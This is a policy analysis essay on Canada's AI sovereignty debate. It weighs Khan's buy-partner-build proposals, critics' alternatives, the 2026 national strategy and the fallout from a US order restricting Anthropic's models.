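| Self-hosted | Canadian institutions, with full control | National security and critical government operations |
| Juridical | A domestic provider under Canadian law alone | Other sensitive systems |
| Contractual | A global provider, under legal and contractual safeguards | Less sensitive systems |

The government would have to classify its information properly to use the tiers. Mullin and Khan think officials classify too much of it as sensitive, which would push ordinary work onto expensive secure systems and keep staff away from better AI tools. The contractual tier also offers less protection than its name implies, because a contract can't release an American company from an American court order.

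For hardware, they propose "managed dependency". Canada would diversify its suppliers and offer electricity and critical minerals in return for guaranteed access to chips. Mullin suggested such a deal with Taiwan. MacMillan supports the general idea in *Canada's Sovereign AI Compute Strategy*, observing that even the United States and China depend on others but have more bargaining power. But MacMillan also notes that Washington restricts where advanced chips can go, so an agreement with Taiwan might not help much in a dispute with the United States, the kind Canadians fear most.

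The other proposals include building open models with allies, bringing together digital policy now spread over at least six federal bodies, and defending Canada's freedom to act in the review of its trade agreement with the United States and Mexico. That agreement bars Canada from making companies use local computing facilities as a condition of doing business. RBC points out that the agreement is less restrictive on federal purchasing and national security, so Ottawa can impose sovereignty requirements on its own suppliers more easily than on private companies.

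### A test for public spending

Mullin said at the launch that almost anything that makes Canada less vulnerable, or gives it more options, helps. That follows from the definition, but it could justify almost any purchase. Khan and Jancik's test deals with the cost by asking three questions about a proposed investment, and a fourth if the Canadian option falls short:

1. Is there a compelling public-interest reason that really concerns sovereignty?
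2. Is the Canadian option competitive, or is the gap acceptable for this use?
3. Can Canada afford to build or buy it, maintain it and keep it up to date?
4. If not, could Canada share it with allies?

An option that passes only the first question is sovereignty for its own sake. They would accept this only in a few cases where the stakes are critical, and otherwise suggest looking at sovereign requirements.

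There is an obvious public interest in, for example, a system that analyses a whole population's health records, because the records are intimate and patients can't replace them the way they can replace a credit card. A Canadian system might be slower or use a weaker model, but that could be acceptable for planning hospital services. Building it would also be a far smaller job than building a general-purpose cloud, so it may well be affordable. Allies could share software or methods without sharing the records.

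Khan and Jancik aren't entirely consistent about health data. They first use Canadians' health data as an example for sovereign requirements, but later say that population-scale health data may justify sovereign ownership. Scale may explain the difference, since a leak from a national database would do far more damage than one from a single clinic. Ownership wouldn't guarantee that a system stayed running. ITIF's *From Sovereignty to Control* (2026) gives the example of a clinical trial on an American cloud. Moving it to a Canadian provider with poorer backups would replace the risk of a political cut-off with the risk of an ordinary failure.

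Replacing the hyperscalers is an easier case to judge. The public has an interest in depending less on three companies, but Khan and Jancik think Canadian alternatives would "decisively" fail on both competitiveness and viability for most uses. Allies have found this difficult too. According to ITIF, the European project Gaia-X began partly as a competitor to the American clouds but narrowed over time to standards and governance. More limited sharing is possible. McLauchlan (2026) reported in *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities* that Canada would join Europe's shared supercomputing programme.

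Khan and Jancik would keep the large American cloud providers and set conditions on them through government contracts. A local company might operate the American technology under its own name, or the government might run it on machines cut off from outside networks. An isolated system could keep working if the supplier withdrew, though it would stop receiving updates.

One weakness of the test, which neither case reveals, is that it covers one investment at a time, while a supplier's leverage builds up across many. A hundred departments could each sensibly conclude that Microsoft is the best choice for routine work, and together they would give Microsoft and the American government a great deal of power over Ottawa. Something like this has already happened. Karadeglija (2025) reported that the federal government had spent almost $1.3 billion on American cloud services since 2021, mostly with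 Microsoft. Khan and Jancik do want critical dependencies spread among suppliers, but their questions set no limit on the total.

### Public AI

Bruce Schneier, a security expert and visiting fellow at the Munk School, argued at the launch that Canada should build "public AI". Universities and public agencies would develop models for Canadians to use, with open access and political accountability. His example was Apertus, a Swiss model whose code, training data and weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) are all public. He also thought a public model would strengthen Canada's bargaining position with the companies.

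Khan is closer to this than his support for Cohere might suggest. He told Poets & Thinkers that he was "a big believer in public AI", and *Sovereign by Design* includes the allied project on open models. But freedom from coercion doesn't provide what Schneier is asking for, because a Canadian company could be immune to foreign pressure and still put its investors ahead of the public. Canadian ownership can also change, and Cohere has recently merged with Germany's Aleph Alpha. A published model would remain available whatever happened to its developer, but it would help less with Khan's worry about losing access to the best models, unless the public version kept up with them.

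### Courts, keys and ownership

Michael Geist accepts the goal of protecting Canadian data but doubts that infrastructure spending will achieve it. In *The Catch-22 of Canadian Digital Sovereignty*, he explains that a US court deciding whether it can order a company to hand over data looks at whether the company has sufficient links to the United States, wherever its servers are. Small Canadian providers may avoid such links but lack the resources to compete. The large telecoms have the resources, but their American links expose them to the same orders as Google or Microsoft. Canadian courts take a similar approach, and one upheld a police demand for data from OVHcloud, a French provider, because the company had a presence in Canada.

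Geist's alternative is stronger privacy law, including heavy penalties for companies that disclose data when Canadian law forbids it. A US court might then narrow its order to avoid forcing the company to break one country's law or the other's. Khan can accept nearly all of this, since he separates residency from sovereignty and puts privacy law first. Geist's argument is more damaging to the juridical tier in *Sovereign by Design*, because few providers may be both large enough to be useful and subject to Canadian law alone.

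ITIF goes further and argues for judging a service by who can read the data, who administers the system, how the provider must respond to legal demands, and whether the customer can switch, rather than by ownership. If the customer alone holds the encryption keys, for example, a provider that receives an American order can hand over only unreadable data. ITIF also points out that hackers linked to China compromised at least 20 Canadian government networks over four years, and that public reports from Microsoft, Google and Amazon show no case of a Canadian company's cloud content going to US law enforcement.

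This is very close to Khan's case for sovereign requirements, and he too has suggested Canadian-held keys. Keys work best for stored data, however. An AI model ordinarily needs readable data, so the provider's machines may have to decrypt it unless special hardware protects it. Keys also can't stop a supplier from ending the service. ITIF's evidence on disclosure comes from years of mostly friendly relations and is of little use for judging that risk. ITIF's remedy is to make switching easy, but customers can switch only if another provider has room for them. If many Canadian organisations had to leave the American clouds at once, they would need spare capacity in Canada or with an ally. This is probably the best argument for Khan's base supply of compute, and it doesn't require Canadian firms to own everything.

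### Data beyond privacy

GoGeomatics' *The Sovereign Illusion* criticizes the whole debate for focusing on chips and data centres while neglecting who governs the data. Foreign platforms can take maps, satellite images and sensor readings that Canadian taxpayers paid for, train their models on them, and sell the results back to Canadian agencies. A fire chief might then rely on a system that Canada neither owns nor controls to decide where to send crews.

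The complaint is partly unfair to Khan. Data governance is one of the seven layers in *Sovereign by Design*, and he called the lack of a modern data framework "a massive gap" at the launch. But the remedy he discusses most is privacy law, which protects information about identifiable people. A satellite image of a burning forest usually contains no such information, so the privacy law Khan wants would do little to solve the fire chief's problem.

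## Buy, partner or build: Khan's answer to the 2026 national strategy

Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney launched AI for All at a Toronto hospital on 4 June 2026. He organised it around three principles: trust, opportunity and sovereignty. Under trust, the government promised to protect children and people's data and privacy. Opportunity covers training and tools for workers, students and businesses. Sovereignty means that Canadians decide for themselves how to build, govern and use AI.

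In *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, the federal government sets targets of nearly $200 billion in economic gains, up to 250,000 new jobs by 2031, and AI use by 60 per cent of businesses by 2034. The growth target is hard to interpret. The document equates it with a 3 per cent rise in GDP, but that would be about $100 billion, since Canada's GDP is a little over $3 trillion. The $200 billion is presumably a total over several years.

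Much of the money is for adoption, including $500 million for regional programmes and $700 million to help smaller firms pay for compute. The government also promised free introductory AI training for everyone, which is close to what Khan asked for in 2025. But the strategy is "light on timelines and details", according to Darpan Magazine's *5 things you need to know about Canada's new AI strategy* (2026).

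### The buying rule

Carney took his rule for government purchases, build-partner-buy, from Canada's defence industrial strategy. For "sovereign capabilities", Ottawa will buy from Canadian firms first. Where Canada can't build something, it will work with allies, and it will buy from abroad "only after exhausting these options".

The written strategy is looser than Carney's version. It applies the rule to AI infrastructure and allows the government to buy existing products "when appropriate". Suppose a department wants a writing assistant. If the assistant counted as a sovereign capability, Carney's version would require officials to rule out Canadian and allied products before buying ChatGPT. The written rule might not apply, but a separate promise to make the government an "anchor customer" for Canadian firms would still favour a local product.

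Khan responded to the speech in Policy Options on 20 August 2026. He thinks the defence order reflects a good instinct but suits only one part of the AI stack.

| Layer | Khan's order | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | Buy, partner, build | Fast adoption matters more than origin |
| Models | Buy, partner, build | The best models change faster than governments can buy |
| Data centres and cloud | Build, partner, buy | They are costly, physical and slow to replace |
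| Chips | Buy, partner, build | Canada has no realistic prospect of making them at scale soon |

Khan compares data centres to frigates because both last for years, so a slow purchase does little harm. He says Canada has the energy, land and expertise to build more data centres. He also cites an estimate from the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, a think tank, that Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold 85 per cent of Canada's public cloud market, against 66 per cent worldwide.

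Judging by those shares, Canada seems to depend on the three companies more than most countries do, but new data centres wouldn't necessarily change this. If a Canadian firm builds a data centre and leases it to Amazon, Amazon's share of the cloud market may grow. Canada also needs cloud companies that customers want to use. The government estimates that commercial users will need 5.5 gigawatts of AI compute by 2030, and the partnerships it is finalising have proposed 850 megawatts by then, about 15 per cent of that. The government expects the hyperscalers to supply much of the total. Khan also accepts their involvement, on terms that serve Canadians.

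If a department spends 18 months commissioning a Canadian model, several newer models may have overtaken it by the time staff receive it. Buying an existing model gives staff a good one now. Canada can also adapt open-weight models, which anyone can download, without training its own from scratch.

Khan would still build where a Canadian firm could keep an advantage, or where the work involves sensitive data, critical infrastructure or national security. He suggests health care and banking, because Canada has valuable data in both, but his first choice is quantum technology.

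Cohere fits awkwardly into this order. Khan wants the government to buy from Canadian firms "where they win on merit", but he also wants Ottawa and leading companies to keep backing Cohere because he sees a risk in failing to raise a national champion. Cohere needs special backing only if it doesn't win on merit, in which case the backing is insurance against losing access to foreign models. That can be worth paying for, but Khan doesn't say how much worse or more expensive a Cohere product could be before Ottawa should buy something else.

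### Speed and the 60 per cent target

Khan's case for buying models and applications depends on the premise that speed of adoption matters more than country of origin. He cites Statistics Canada figures that put business adoption of AI at 19.2 per cent in mid-2026, up from 12.2 per cent a year earlier. To reach 60 per cent by mid-2034, adoption must rise another 40.8 points, or about 5 points a year. At the past year's pace of 7 points, it would reach 60 per cent in 2032. Adoption in mid-2026 was also higher than businesses had planned, as only 14.5 per cent had expected to use AI by then.

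The target therefore looks reachable, but the figures aren't evidence for buying first over building first. Nearly all of the 7-point rise came before Carney announced his rule, so it can't show whether the rule slows adoption. The rule also covers only Ottawa's purchases, so the businesses counted in the target can still choose whatever they like.

The next 40 points may not come as easily, since Khan expects later adopters to be harder to reach. According to the strategy, 78 per cent of firms that don't use AI don't see how it would benefit the goods or services they provide. Those firms need a useful application and someone to show them how it works. They probably care much less whether the underlying model comes from Toronto or San Francisco. This supports Khan's emphasis on training, but it also suggests that changing federal buying rules would have a limited effect on reaching the target.

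Khan, whose consultancy advises organisations on AI, has a commercial interest in fast adoption.

### Four mechanisms and two examples

Khan proposes four mechanisms, starting with an update to the federal system for classifying data by sensitivity. With clear thresholds, officials would know which kinds of data could go on which cloud.

He would then create a standing review of major AI investments to assess whether Canada can buy the system, should partner on it, or must build it. Shared Services Canada, the federal IT agency, could apply this test to its own investments.

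The government would also publish a definition of "sovereign capability", the phrase that determines when Carney's rule applies, and might publish its reasons for major decisions. In their Deloitte brief, Khan and Jancik complain that people use "AI sovereignty" so loosely that it "risks meaning nothing". The fourth mechanism is a compact of middle powers.

Khan's article contrasts a chatbot that drafts blog posts with the Canada Revenue Agency's taxpayer records. The blog posts will be public, so the chatbot handles little sensitive data. Several good products exist, and if one disappeared, staff could switch to another or write the posts themselves. The department should buy the best one, and such a small purchase probably shouldn't go to the review.

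Suppose the tax agency wants to use AI to look for fraud in its records. The data is highly sensitive, so "buy the best product" is no longer enough. The review could still lead to different choices for the cloud and the model. Canada might build the cloud, since Khan favours a sovereign cloud for the most sensitive public data. The agency could then run an open-weight model there, or buy one whose supplier allows this, and keep the records inside the system. The published definition of "sovereign capability" might cover the cloud but not the model. Without a definition, a minister could stretch the phrase to cover any Canadian firm that wanted a contract.

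However, data sensitivity is an incomplete guide to whether to buy, partner or build. A system that predicts where a wildfire will spread may use mostly public data, but people could die if the system became unavailable during a fire. Khan lists critical infrastructure among the reasons to build, but a data classification can't measure the harm from an interruption, so reviewers would need to assess that separately.

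Khan treats sensitivity as a reason to build at home, but officials may disagree. Reevely (2026) reported that the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's cyberspying agency, claims a blanket exemption from the Buy Canadian policy on the grounds that everything it does is a "sensitive operation".

Under the middle-power compact, countries that Canada already trusts on defence and intelligence would pool compute, align safety standards and form a buyers' club. Much of this was already federal policy. AI for All proposes that democracies pool compute and purchasing power, building on the Sovereign Technology Alliance that Canada and Germany launched in February 2026. Khan credits that alliance and would turn it into a broader standing arrangement.

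A buyers' club makes sense for compute, because no Canadian programme can match American spending. Four American companies alone expect to put US$725 billion into infrastructure in 2026, according to the University of Georgia's *Anthropic’s AI shutdown and the risk to Canada’s data centres*. The club's leverage is less certain. An essay at Tech Policy Press draws on the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who argue that bargaining power comes from a position that others can't leave without unacceptable harm to themselves. A cloud company might offer a large group of governments better prices or guaranteed capacity to win their business, but the US government is less likely to give up an export control for the sake of one company's sales.

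### When a supplier has to stop selling

Buying first is a weak plan if a government can force the seller to stop, as happened eight days after Carney's speech. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company's two most advanced models. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and Washington cited national security. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models kept working, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*.

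Canadians regained access to Fable on 1 July, according to BetaKit's *Canadians can once again access Anthropic’s Fable after US lifts ban*. The immediate damage was probably small, because Fable had been out for only three days and few organisations could have come to depend on it. A similar order issued a year after release, and covering older models as well, would have been far more disruptive.

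Mythos 5 was available only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos model* reported that the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security had gained access to an earlier model, Mythos Preview, at the start of June. The order named Mythos 5, so it isn't clear that the centre lost anything. But some American organisations got Mythos 5 back after US approval on 26 June, while Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) said on 30 June that access for other partners, including those abroad, was still under discussion. The next day Anthropic announced that it had restored both models, and BetaKit was still asking whether Canadian organisations could use Mythos. Khan's worry about Canada losing its place in the queue fits this part of the episode well.

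Gillies and Ma (2026) reported in *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI* that Carney blamed overreliance on a few models and said it is "never a good idea to have one option". Chattopadhyay (2026) went further in *The Lesson for Canada in the Anthropic Ban*, arguing that a foreign government can revoke access but "capability endures", so countries should start building.

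That is the best case against Khan's order, but AI capability lasts only while someone keeps paying to renew it. A Canadian model trained this year would still run in 2028, but much better ones would probably be available by then. An opinion piece in The Korea Times (2026) makes this point and concludes that countries should seek reliable access to the best models, wherever they come from. Khan takes a similar position. His August article doesn't mention the June withdrawal, but it defines sovereignty partly as having options if someone turns off important tools.

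Open-weight models are one such option, since neither the developer nor Washington can switch off a copy that an organisation has already downloaded. The organisation still needs staff and hardware to run it, and may have to accept weaker performance. Khan cites Stanford University's finding that the best closed models remain American and still beat the best open ones, though the gap has shrunk. Many of the best open models are Chinese, which may rule them out for some government work. Cohere offers another option, with models that customers can run on their own hardware. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, who stood to gain customers from the American order, called it a "massive wake-up call" (Hemmadi, 2026, *U.S. controls on Anthropic show need for AI alternatives, not reliance*).

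Using several suppliers helps if one company fails or raises its prices, but two American suppliers offer little protection from the American government. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that OpenAI had also been asked to limit its newest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. A useful backup would have to come from outside the United States or already be running on machines that Canada controls. Khan's plan to build data centres would help with the second option only if the centres had a suitable model installed and spare capacity to run it.

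Before the June order, Bruce Tong, a former banker who writes on AI and public finance, had proposed a way to arrange this. In Policy Options, he suggested a "minimum sovereignty test" for AI in critical services such as hospitals, tax administration, courts and emergency management. Officials would ask whether they could move the work to Canadian legal control, audit the data and keep the service running if the supplier withdrew. Each contract would also set aside a share of its value, a "portability reserve", for backup capacity and the cost of switching.

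Tong leaves the size of the reserve to the Treasury Board. At 5 per cent, the reserve on a $10 million fraud-detection contract would be $500,000. The tax agency could use that money to keep its data in a format other systems can read, and to test a second model before it needed one. If the main supplier withdrew, the agency might catch less fraud for a while, but it could keep working.

This improves on Khan's review because it requires an exit plan even when buying is the right choice. It is also compatible with his order, since Tong would let agencies use the best foreign tool. The main difficulty is capacity, because a hospital can't move to a Canadian data centre that has no room or electricity. Tong considers the main constraint to be electricity, which depends largely on the provinces. The working paper *Canada's AI Access Problem* (2026) recommends similar measures and describes them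 as "instruments, not guarantees".

The government's November pledge of another 500 megawatts of sovereign compute could supply some of that capacity. The pledge concerns infrastructure, where Khan and Carney already agree on building first, so it doesn't settle how departments should choose their models.

### Rights and regulation

Another objection to AI for All is that it puts adoption and industry ahead of people's rights. The strategy recognises that AI will make important decisions about hiring, lending, health care and public services. It promises privacy and online-safety laws, another $50 million for CAISI and a certification programme for trustworthy products, but not a general AI act. It mentions protection from algorithmic bias, but none of the specific legal measures it lists would require an employer or software company to test a hiring system for bias.

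The Dais, a Toronto think tank, argued before the strategy came out that digital sovereignty should begin with laws and enforcement to protect citizens and consumers from dominant foreign technology companies. Khan says little about such protections in his article. He mentions Bill C-36 mainly as a good moment to update data classification.

This omission matters even if adoption is the only goal. The strategy says low trust and low AI literacy are holding adoption back, and cites a survey that ranked Canada 42nd of 47 countries on trust in AI. Stronger protections might therefore lead more people to use AI, but would do little to increase adoption among the many firms that see no use for it.

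Khan's purchasing review could provide some protection if it required suppliers to test their systems for bias before Ottawa signed a contract. This requirement would cover software the federal government buys, but not software private employers use.
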